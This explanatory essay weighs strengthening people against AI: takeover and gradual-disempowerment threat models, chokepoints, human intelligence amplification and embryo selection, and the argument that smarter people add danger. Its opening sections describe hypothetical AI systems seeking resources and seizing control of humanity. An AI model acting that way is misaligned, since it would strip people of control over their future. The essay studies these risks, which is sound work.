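# Strengthening people against AI, and the dangers that stronger people bring

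## What it means to strengthen people against AI

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), human empowerment means any measure that increases what people can know, do or enforce, to protect them against AI systems that might otherwise outmatch them. Proposals include making people more intelligent, giving governments and citizens AI tools, and keeping the supply of AI chips under human control. Much other work on AI safety tries to change the AI systems themselves, chiefly through alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Empowering people can also be dangerous, because a person, firm or state strong enough to withstand AI may also be strong enough to subdue or kill other people.

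### The two threats

AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity against its will. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual case for expecting it. On this view, some future systems will pursue goals. They will tend to seek money, machinery and political influence, which help with almost any goal, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that their goals include respect for human flourishing. Bales considers several of these steps speculative. He thinks the case for radical disempowerment depends heavily on systems having "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large scales and can always absorb more resources.

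Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, and it can happen without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems cannot run without people. Wages have taken about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so an economy that ignored human wants would lose its workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which pushed them to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler has to staff the security forces with humans, who can refuse an order.

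Kulveit and colleagues' most concrete evidence is the rentier state, whose government lives off oil or similar income. Such a government taxes little, its citizens take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. They expect AI to put every state in something like that position. Firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. People's loss of influence in one system then spreads to others, as when companies use their profits to shape law and public opinion.

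In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence. In the harsher one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. This is one form of lock-in, a situation that the people living in it can no longer change.

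This argument rests on a proposed mechanism and historical analogy, with little direct measurement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a career-advice profile that takes the risk seriously, lists the reply that advanced AI will help people notice and fix the problem. A more damaging objection accepts most of the mechanism but disputes the outcome. If each AI system faithfully serves its owner, the owners should keep what the systems earn, and it is hard to see how they would lose control. The likelier result would be rule by shareholders or officials, which would still be bad for everyone else, but the main danger would come from other humans.

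### Why it matters to be needed

A party's bargaining power is its ability to obtain better terms by granting or withholding something others need. It depends on the other side's next best option. Suppose a clerk's work is worth 100 a day to a firm and nobody else can do it. The clerk can hold out for anything up to 100. If software can do the same work for 40 a day, the firm will pay the clerk at most 40, even if it never buys the software. A ruler who could replace soldiers or taxpayers with machines would have the same reason to offer those people less.

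Leduc and Liu (2024) build this into a model of the business cycle. In their model, the mere threat of automation weakens workers in wage negotiations. This threat grows in a boom, so wages rise less than they otherwise would.

There is now some evidence that AI has this effect. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) tracks US occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It ranks them by how many of their tasks language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can perform or speed up. In knowledge-intensive industries such as finance and information, most jobs score near 0.55 on an index from zero to one, so AI can perform or speed up roughly half of their tasks. The index dates from 2024, and newer models can probably do more.

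By 2025, median hourly wages in occupations highly exposed to AI (the 90th percentile of exposure) had fallen by 4.9% relative to those in barely exposed ones (the 10th). For advertised wages, the relative fall reached 8.7% by 2026. Employment did not detectably change, but the yearly rate at which exposed workers left for another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Their decisions to leave also came to depend less on pay, which gives employers more room to set wages. These figures compare occupations, and they measure exposure to AI rather than its use. Still, they suggest that as of mid-2026 AI is capable enough to weaken many office workers' position, but that firms have not yet cut those workers in large numbers.

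In *The pressing threat to workers isn't AI*, the Economic Policy Institute blames policy for workers' weak position: unions have shrunk, the federal minimum wage has lost value, and policymakers have changed their goals in managing the economy. That may well be right about the decades before ChatGPT, but it explains less well why a gap would open afterwards between occupations inside the same firms.

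Bargaining power also affects the risk of AI takeover. Bales points out that if an AI system benefits from human labour and humans could damage it, it may do better by trading with people than by attacking them. But people's usefulness and ability to do damage would also give the system its motive to control them. A system far beyond human ability would have little to gain from our labour and little to fear from us. So stronger people are not necessarily safer from AI. A lot depends on whether force or trade would serve the AI better, which Bales leaves open.

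### Three routes

Human intelligence amplification is any method that makes people, living or not yet born, much more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Its supporters hope that such people could solve problems that today's researchers can't, including AI alignment.

Another approach is to spread AI tools across institutions and the public. In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want decentralised technology that keeps people economically relevant, because they doubt that better institutions alone would be stable. The post *the best approaches for mitigating the intelligence curse* proposes that every person have an aligned AI representative, as good as anyone else's, to advise them and pursue their interests at their direction. This would demand a lot of AI companies, which would have to sell access like a commodity, without terms of service that give them control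 over the customer. One way to avoid depending on these companies is to use an open-weight model, an AI model whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and change it.

People can use AI as a tool and still lose control of their work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI acting alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output departs from what people without AI would have valued, important work drifts away from human values even though a person approves all of it.

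The remaining route relies on chokepoints, which are inputs that AI needs and few parties supply, so that whoever controls one can restrict everyone else. The usual candidate is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and specifically the advanced chips that provide it. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* applies the idea to countries that do not build leading AI models. Leicht advises them to supply things the leader needs, such as advanced manufacturing and data centres, because a country without leverage cannot meaningfully resist demands over its land, resources or military bases.

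Amplification and AI tools are meant to keep people worth employing, consulting and obeying. Chokepoints don't require people to change, but only those who control a chokepoint gain bargaining power.

### Power to and power over

People often describe all this as giving power to "humanity", which hides the question of who gets it. Bales distinguishes two meanings of power. Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and he is most concerned with the capacity to build a flourishing life. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. It can be harmless, such as when a good basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their benefit. Illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, always harms someone, because someone must be dominated. But people can gain power-to without anyone losing out. For example, a researcher who cures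 cancer may become rich and influential, and the patients can do more as well.

Power-to can help people acquire power-over, and some ways of gaining power-to take money, land or materials that others were relying on.

Bales applies the distinction to AI systems and humans, and sets aside human groups that use AI to seize power, but it fits them too. Suppose AI doubled what a country can produce and defend, and one ministry controlled all of the AI. The population's total power-to would grow enormously, but nearly everyone in the country would also be subject to a power-over that they could not refuse.

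Measures of humanity's influence as a whole don't show how that influence is divided among people. Bales calls humanity "disenfranchised" when humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. By his definition, humanity is not disenfranchised in a world run on one dictator's whims, since the dictator is human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores human agency from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that the score leaves open how people share that influence.

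### Two ways to go wrong

One failure of empowerment is power concentration, in which the ability to make and enforce decisions shifts from many people to few. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a single country, company or person ends up with almost all global power. A human takeover occurs when one person or a small group gains lasting, unchecked control over a country or the world with the help of AI. One path to it is an AI-enabled coup, in which people seize state power by using AI to do work that once needed many people to cooperate.

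The other failure is that many people gain the means to cause destruction. How bad this is depends partly on uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. It also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given gain in ability helps attackers or defenders more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that terrorists and rogue states could misuse widely available AI. It adds that spreading even a harmless-looking system is dangerous if the system helps with AI research, because more parties can then build frontier AI, and a pause needs all of them to agree.

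Keeping dangerous tools from most people requires someone with the power to withhold them, and breaking up that power makes the tools widely available again, so the obvious remedy for either danger worsens the other. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes free societies as living in a "narrow corridor", a phrase from the scholars Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. On one side is a "despotic Leviathan", a state whose AI lets it watch and control everyone. On the other is an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its authority to private groups with AI of their own.

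Kulveit and colleagues find a similar problem in measures against gradual disempowerment. If the state taxes AI companies and supports citizens who can no longer earn, it makes up for their economic loss. But the citizens then depend on the state, which no longer needs their taxes.

A hypothetical example of a chokepoint is a country that has the only factory for the chips every advanced AI system needs. While nobody can copy the factory, the country's government can refuse to sell chips, demand safety tests from buyers, and cut off a developer whose system looks out of control. If the country is small, the factory also gives it the leverage that Leicht thinks such countries need against a stronger ally.

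Even if humans control the AI throughout, the government could keep the best chips for itself. It could automate its army and tax office, sell the other chips on its own terms, and live off the proceeds much as an oil state does. Other countries would depend on it, and its citizens would have less to withhold from it than before. It might then make this arrangement last, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country at the technological frontier could use temporary influence over international rules to solidify its power.

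Suppose instead that other states become afraid, obtain the designs and build nine more factories. No government can dictate terms any longer, but none can block a buyer alone either. Stopping a dangerous project, such as an attempt to build a weapon with AI's help, now requires all ten states to refuse it hardware. They could restore the power to refuse by putting all the factories under a single international authority, but whoever captured that authority would have the same power the first government had.

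## The case for raising human intelligence

The best-known argument that more intelligent people could solve alignment is in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who writes as TsviBT, argues more broadly that smarter people would reduce the danger even if they never worked on alignment.

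### Why today's researchers may not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible, but that humans are nowhere near solving it and, worse, can't reliably tell when they have. They compare the field to alchemy. Knowing how to turn lead into gold should feel different from merely believing you can, yet alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves. Such mistakes usually do limited harm, because they don't kill everyone and other scientists can learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

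Many AI researchers would rather get AI to do the alignment work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would already be dangerous. They add that researchers have no correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether its proposals are safe. The last claim is disputable, since people can often check an answer they could never have found, such as a mathematical proof. The two camps disagree in large part about whether people could check an alignment proposal in the same way.

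On this view, more intelligent humans would avoid the difficulty because humans come "pre-aligned". They would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that even the smartest people share our basic prosocial motives. They wouldn't have to become superintelligent themselves, only smart enough to work out how to build a superintelligence deliberately, whereas today's developers grow AI systems they don't understand.

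Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, well before anyone could see satellite clocks drift apart. They suggest that people somewhat more able than that might catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

This extrapolates from a handful of geniuses. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no evidence that people judge their own ideas better as they become more intelligent, and they themselves cite the saying that science advances "one funeral at a time". The old guard in that saying included very able scientists. The claim about motives is easier to accept for modest changes, since someone slightly cleverer than von Neumann would still be a person. But people with ordinary human motives can want power, and a group capable of building superintelligence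 would have an unusual chance to take it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab, and they note that any group can suffer from bad incentives or from members who pursue their own interests while acting on others' behalf. They think these problems are manageable if the people are visibly altruistic and charitable from the start, if their intelligence rises only slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They don't describe that institution. They say keeping such people honest would be hard, but much less hopeless than controlling inhuman minds that nobody understands.

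They also insist that frontier AI development be shut down first, because the plan needs many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work. Such people, they say outright, could not win a race against AI companies over the next six years. They invite people who dislike human enhancement to support the shutdown anyway. Even with a shutdown, they consider it very uncertain that the plan would work, and they recommend trying other approaches alongside it.

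### Would a smarter humanity be safer from AI?

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether amplification would raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He focuses on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what human minds can do. He says he partly defers to Yudkowsky, so his case is not independent of Yudkowsky's. But several of his own arguments would hold even if enhanced people never solved alignment.

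The quickest argument for raising human intelligence comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). Suppose someone believes that making people more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord would ask that person whether making people less intelligent would be good. Anyone who says no, as most people do, must think that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours were one, and anyone who believes it is should explain why. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

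One of their examples of this bias is a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% preferred the service they already had.

An opponent of enhancement can still try to explain why the present level is best, or why society should stay there regardless. Bostrom and Ord consider four attempts:

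- Evolution would already have found the best level.
- The transition would cost too much.
- The risks outweigh the gains.
- Morality concerns benefits to people who will exist anyway, so it gives us no reason to create different people with better lives.

They reject all four in the case of intelligence. For example, scarce food and dangerous births limited how large human brains could evolve to be, but modern diets and caesarean sections have eased both constraints.

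Benson-Tilsen applies the reversal test to AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk and that the present level is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. He says this isn't really a proof, and its first premise is open to challenge. The test only challenges people who think that both raising and lowering intelligence would be bad. Someone who fears AI above all could consistently answer that a less intelligent humanity would build AGI later, or never.

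MIRI once left this question open. Its *New Paper* (2013) suggested that a smarter humanity might be wiser, and so more likely to get AI right, but might also reach AGI sooner. The paper's reason was that research on making AI powerful is easier to divide among many people than research on making it safe. Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, such as those Benson-Tilsen wants, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

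He also argues that people want AGI because they expect it to bring cures, longer lives and cheap goods. If millions of brilliant people were already supplying these, fewer people would accept the risks of building it, and AI developers would lose their best public justification. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI projects and negotiating treaties. It could take better care of gifted children, some of whom, he suspects, are drawn to AI after being isolated or bullied at school (he has no idea whether this is 4% or 40% of them). His evidence is that health, leisure and peace have improved over the centuries as societies grew richer. But that growth also paid for AI research. Companies also build AI for profit and states build it to keep up with rivals, and a cure for cancer would remove neither motive.

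The argument most relevant to power concentration depends on who gets the technology. Benson-Tilsen thinks most people don't want anyone to build AGI, but a minority is trying anyway. Societies normally restrain such minorities through a moral majority's rules and disapproval. If only a few people can use a technology that makes them more capable, a deviant minority may capture it, or those few may start to deviate. If everyone can use it, the majority also gets better at enforcing its rules. The argument therefore supports wide access as much as amplification, and doesn't support a technology that only the rich or a single government can use. It also assumes that the majority's ability to enforce its rules would grow at least as fast as the minority's ability to evade them.

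Benson-Tilsen also claims that good outcomes take more ideas to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Making nuclear material melt down is easier than getting usable power from it. People who want a safe AGI, or a good government, also get very few attempts, so they must work out most of the answer in advance. People who only want a powerful AI can keep trying and learning from each failure until they succeed. Greater intelligence should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones.

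The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu start from the same observation, that harming is easier than helping, and conclude that smarter people would be more dangerous. If a single fact had to decide the question, I would choose what limits the people who want to do harm and the people who want to prevent it. More intelligence adds little to the threat if would-be destroyers already know enough, but it could add a great deal if they lack skill.

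Lastly, Benson-Tilsen hopes that more intelligent AI developers would become afraid of what they are building. A leading developer today can dismiss worried outsiders as people who don't understand the technology. This would be harder if many people who were plainly more able, and better informed about AI, agreed that nobody should build AGI. Benson-Tilsen concedes that clever people deceive themselves too, though he thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete. The argument depends on AGI being as lethal as he believes. If it isn't, smarter developers would presumably recognize that too and continue building it.

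Some people expect many of the newly enhanced to join AI companies. He takes this worry seriously and has written a companion piece on the possible harms, but he replies that steering society's cleverest people away from dangerous work is itself a hard problem, which may take more intelligence to solve. That may be true, but one could say the same about any harm that amplification caused, so his reply doesn't show whether the gains would arrive before the damage.

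### How much embryo selection can add

IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA in a few cells from each embryo, and computes a polygenic score for each one. This score adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents have the embryo with the best score implanted.

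The average gain from choosing the best embryo is roughly its distance above the embryos' average, in standard deviations, multiplied by the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. According to the summary in Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) put the standard deviation among siblings at 7.5 IQ points and simulated ten million couples. Multiplying 1.54 by 7.5 gives the paper's result, an average gain of about 11.5 points. Returns diminish quickly, since the best of a hundred embryos is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, for a gain of about 19 points.

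Real scores don't separate siblings nearly that well. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time, with a wide range of possible results for any one child. They also checked such predictions against 28 families with up to 20 grown children each, according to Medical Xpress' *Simulations suggest embryo selection based on traits like height or IQ* (2019). In most of these families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest. The studies discussed here include no comparable test of scores for intelligence.

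Better scores would help, but ordinary scores partly detect differences that are no use for choosing embryos. Families differ in their circumstances as well as their genes, and a score built from unrelated people can mix the two, whereas embryos of the same couple differ only in their genes. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* therefore starts from comparisons between siblings, in which the measured genetic variants account for about 14% of the variation in IQ. By the same arithmetic as before, even a perfect score based on those variants would add only about 6 points when parents choose from ten embryos, half of Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

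Enthusiasts have reached similar numbers. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of about 2 IQ points from choosing between two embryos, 6 from ten and 11.5 from two hundred, and concludes that choosing among more embryos will never produce extraordinary children. Many couples have only about five embryos, and some of those don't survive storage or don't implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos, using the best genetic score available in 2016. When he modelled the losses in two groups of real IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other.

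So the embryo selection clinics can now perform won't produce researchers like those Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Shulman and Bostrom expected its effects over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic. They saw more potential in combining it with eggs and sperm made from stem cells, which would allow iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations in a fraction of a human generation. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

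### Larger changes, and the wait for them

Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level he puts at about one person in a trillion. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that the method that will work is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high intelligence. Laboratories might produce such a cell by editing its DNA, by selecting among whole chromosomes, or by repeated rounds of selection in cell culture.

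He supports the idea with a calculation. Existing polygenic scores explain over 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is the square root of that, a little over one-third. If a laboratory could raise a genome's score by ten standard deviations, IQ should rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

The sum assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up far beyond the range ever measured in people. It also treats the whole correlation as causal. If half of it reflected family circumstances, the gain would be only 25 points. Even 3.3 standard deviations is less than half of his target, so an average couple would need far better scores or much stronger selection to have a child at that level. No one can yet make the required cell develop safely, either. DNA carries chemical marks that help determine which genes are active, and researchers don't fully know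 how to set them to produce a healthy child. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck.

Other methods would work on adults. One is to edit intelligence-related variants into brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, since the edits would miss many cells, could damage DNA and would come after childhood learning is over. That would still be a big step for someone already among the most capable scientists. Brain implants could add connections between distant parts of a brain, or link two brains. When he wrote the overview in 2024, implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thought a major effect on problem-solving would need over a million. The electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded.

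If a method for adults worked, its users could return to their research straight away, whereas a child has to grow up first. In *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years from birth to useful research, citing von Neumann's early start in mathematics. Riccardo Zucco, a commenter on that post, thinks 20 to 25 is more realistic. A child conceived today through ordinary embryo selection would begin research in the 2040s, with an advantage of perhaps a few IQ points. Gwern guessed that iterated selection was more than ten years away and might take decades. If it took another ten years, the first people born through it would start research in the 2050s.

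Benson-Tilsen agrees that pausing or slowing AI is the top priority, but he argues that faster progress on amplification is still worthwhile because even a long pause has to end somehow. He estimates that if enhanced people could offer a way out in 40 years instead of 50, existential risk would fall by about a percentage point, even if AGI is more likely than not to arrive within 15 years. He also thinks the prospect of smarter people would show that humanity need not stake everything on AGI. But one reader of the overview, who had spent several years researching amplification, moved to AI alignment because there seemed to be too little time for even one generation.

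The pessimists seem right that germline amplification would come too late unless AI development stops for decades. This is consistent with what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but it means that people who expect AI companies to keep developing AI can't count on germline amplification for much protection.

### A chosen team or open access

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would help humanity through the transition to superintelligence. On the same page they mention a large number of researchers, so the team need not be tiny. Whatever its size, they picture the team working on a specific task inside an institution that can supervise it.

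Benson-Tilsen favors what he calls reprogenetics, technology that would let parents make genetic choices for their future children. He wants it to be cheap, legal and open to anyone, and he wants a liberal and diverse democracy to develop it first. When a commenter objected that inventors don't get to decide how society uses their technology, he agreed, so he doesn't expect a list of permitted and banned uses to solve the problem. He hopes instead that wide access would prevent a separate class from forming, because the children would come from varied backgrounds and overlap in ability with everyone else.

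Yudkowsky and Soares call their proposal modest, while Benson-Tilsen calls his strong. But even somebody two steps beyond Einstein would be extraordinary. The two sides differ more clearly in what would keep the enhanced people in check. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on choosing the right people and raising their abilities slowly. An institution could do this with adults, because it can observe their conduct and halt their treatment. But the method Benson-Tilsen considers most likely to work acts on embryos. Nobody can see whether an embryo is altruistic, and the child receives the whole genetic change at once. The child also can't consent, and might grow up with no wish to work on alignment.

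Open access avoids assigning children a career, but it gives up control over what they do with their abilities. It also depends on public acceptance. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates that only 30% of people favour using the technology to increase intelligence. If the rest declined to use it, the advantage would go to the minority who wanted it, which is what he warns against in his argument about the moral majority.

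## The case that smarter people would be a new danger

Persson and Savulescu first argued that smarter people would be more dangerous in a 2008 paper and developed the argument in a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They write about cognitive enhancement, a broader term than amplification because it includes drugs that slightly improve memory or learning. They do not oppose enhancement in general, but they fear that people will become more capable without caring more about one another, and that a few will use the new knowledge to kill on an enormous scale.

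### One malicious person may be enough

The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the 2008 argument as five claims before attacking them. In brief:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science progresses, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions, for example with biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
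3. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to cause such harm, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse still.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, worry most about what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They trace the danger to a mismatch between human morality and modern technology. Our morality evolved in small groups whose simple tools affected only their immediate surroundings. In the middle of the twentieth century, nuclear weapons gave a few states the power to destroy the world, and perhaps millions of people will gain that power by other means this century.

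Some invented numbers show why the size of that group matters. Suppose that each person able to destroy the world has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If ten people have the ability, the yearly risk is about one in 100,000. If a million people have it and act independently, the risk is about 63%, even though each person is no more likely to do it. On this view, cognitive enhancement is dangerous if it gives more people the ability to destroy the world.

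Harris argues mainly against the first claim, which he calls "manifestly absurd". The 2008 paper cited Seung-Hui Cho, who shot 32 people at Virginia Tech in a few minutes, and said people can almost never save that many lives so quickly. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009. He also points to vaccines, which take seconds to give and have saved enormous numbers of lives.

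Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues need an existing threat and someone in a position to stop it. Most drivers could kill many people on any day by driving into a crowd, but will never have the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took the World Health Organization ten years of work in every country, whereas people who released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster.

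They are right about the opportunities. Their claim that killing does more harm than saving does good is less convincing. They argue that a killer takes away someone's whole future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the countless conditions for having one. But they define a benefit as making someone better off than they would have been without the act, and by that definition each passenger on Schuringa's flight gained all the years the bomber would have taken. The two sides are unequal because stopping one attacker does not stop the next, and an attacker who causes Ultimate Harm only has to succeed once.

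### Would holding back enhancement help?

Harris has better objections to the other claims. He argues that incompetence, as well as malice, can cause disasters, and cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning about "global village idiots". Making people cleverer might do a lot to reduce incompetence, which making them kinder would do little to fix. Harris also objects to waiting for moral enhancement, because people die every day from causes that faster science could have prevented, and nobody knows how long moral enhancement would take to develop, if it ever works.

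He also notices that the proposed remedy doesn't match the threat. If one malicious person is enough, making malice rarer doesn't help much. In the invented example, halving everyone's chance of using their ability would only cut the yearly risk from 63% to 39%. Moral enhancement would have to reduce each person's chance by about 99% to bring the yearly risk down to 1%.

Persson and Savulescu reply that they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary, not that it was sufficient, and that they called scientific progress worse "in one respect", not overall. In later work they do speculate that technological development has been for the worse overall since it first made Ultimate Harm possible, and will remain so until people can handle that power responsibly. Even so, they deny wanting to pause cognitive enhancement. They want research into biological means of moral enhancement to start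 urgently, and this research may need the faster science that cognitive enhancement would bring.

Here they come close to conceding Elizabeth Fenton's main objection in *The perils of failing to enhance*, that nobody can slow science down and also speed up the part of it that would make people more altruistic. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that the original proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement.

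Fenton also disputes how Persson and Savulescu weigh the risks. They compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and they think entering it would be "almost crazy". Fenton replies that the gain looks small only to people who already live well. Someone whose crops are failing, or whose child has an untreatable disease, could gain a great deal. She adds that holding back can also end in catastrophe. Her example is climate change, which today's scientists and economists might not solve in time but cleverer ones might.

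This last point seems decisive against any general rule to hold back. Persson and Savulescu give special weight to even slight risks of a major catastrophe, but that favours caution only if the possible catastrophes all come from making people smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares want more intelligent researchers because they expect everyone to die without them. The argument still supports the modest conclusion that smarter people would add to one kind of danger, but it leaves open whether to make people smarter.

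Fenton suspects that the argument assumes an optimum level of intelligence, above which humans become a danger to themselves. If so, it is open to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, unless Persson and Savulescu are willing to say that less capable people would have been safer, at least since the invention of nuclear weapons.

### Who would run the moral remedy?

Moral bioenhancement means using drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to improve people's motives. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they think have a biological basis. They doubt that education can do enough, because people often know what is right but don't do it. In their 2008 paper, they say that if safe and effective methods existed, using them should be compulsory.

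Harris objects that doing good has no merit unless one is free to do otherwise. He also worries that a treatment meant to dull wrongful hatred might also dull the hatred people rightly feel for torturers. Persson and Savulescu answer that an enhanced person would act as the most moral people do now, for the same reasons, and that nobody thinks such people are unfree.

That answer doesn't deal with the people who would administer the treatment. *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), from the Uehiro Centre, points out that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu believe, those same people would have to design the programme. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, objects to the power the administrators would hold. He discusses Savulescu and Persson's "God machine", an imaginary device that intervenes only when someone chooses to act immorally.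 Sparrow argues that a person under such a machine may still be unfree, because freedom means not being subject to another's domination. He thinks any technology for shaping behaviour is much more likely to be used for ill than for good.

Sparrow adds, in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, that the treatment would need to reach the whole of society to deliver its promised benefits. So using it to stop one person from destroying everything would require an authority able to alter everyone, including its critics. The treatment might also increase the threat from some malicious people while reducing it from others, according to *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*. One can imagine more altruism strengthening the resolve of a fanatic who believes he is killing for humanity's benefit.

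### AI research may gain more than regulation

Persson and Savulescu mention AI only in passing, as one of several technologies that might be misused. Benson-Tilsen's companion piece on the harms of amplification, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists ways amplification could lead to an AGI disaster even if nobody wants one. He wrote the list to test his own view and doesn't believe everything on it, though some items make him hesitate.

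The most important concern is that smarter people would speed up AI research that is hard to regulate. Intelligence helps most where progress depends on difficult ideas, and less where it depends on money, permission or patience. Benson-Tilsen roughly divides work on making AI more powerful into "red" and "blue" research. Red research scales up methods that already work, and needs large training runs and data centres. Blue research looks for new ideas, often on ordinary computers, so it would gain the most directly. It is also harder to regulate, because a government can detect a data centre from its use of energy and chips but can't easily detect a few people working on a theory.

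Red research would also gain from the high pay and status it offers. Benson-Tilsen notes that people are still joining it despite prominent warnings, and he sees no reason to expect enhanced children to choose differently. AI companies are also well placed to recruit them. Companies might speed up their work if they feared that enhanced people would soon overtake or stop them.

Regulation depends on slower processes. Someone has to explain the danger to voters and officials, who need time to understand it, and governments then have to negotiate rules while lobbyists work against them. Most of the adults involved would not have been enhanced. Benson-Tilsen compares the result to tax evasion and media piracy, where the balance between evaders and enforcers can shift quite suddenly, and enforcement may fail once the evaders get far enough ahead.

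Alignment research also needs hard ideas, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it would gain less from smarter people than research on powerful AI would. In AI research, many people can try different things at once and quickly see what works. In alignment, he says, most of the important problems appear only in AGI itself, and researchers must understand many known obstacles before they can make progress. Plenty of researchers who experiment on today's models would dispute this. If he is right, alignment benefits mainly from people of extraordinary ability, while AI development also benefits from large numbers of fairly clever people.

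This would be a reason to worry about embryo selection, which offers gains of a few IQ points rather than geniuses like von Neumann. But small gains would also increase the number of people with very high IQs. If a whole generation gained 3 points, and IQ still followed a bell curve, the number of people above 160 would slightly more than double. A gain that widespread would require nearly all parents to use embryo selection.

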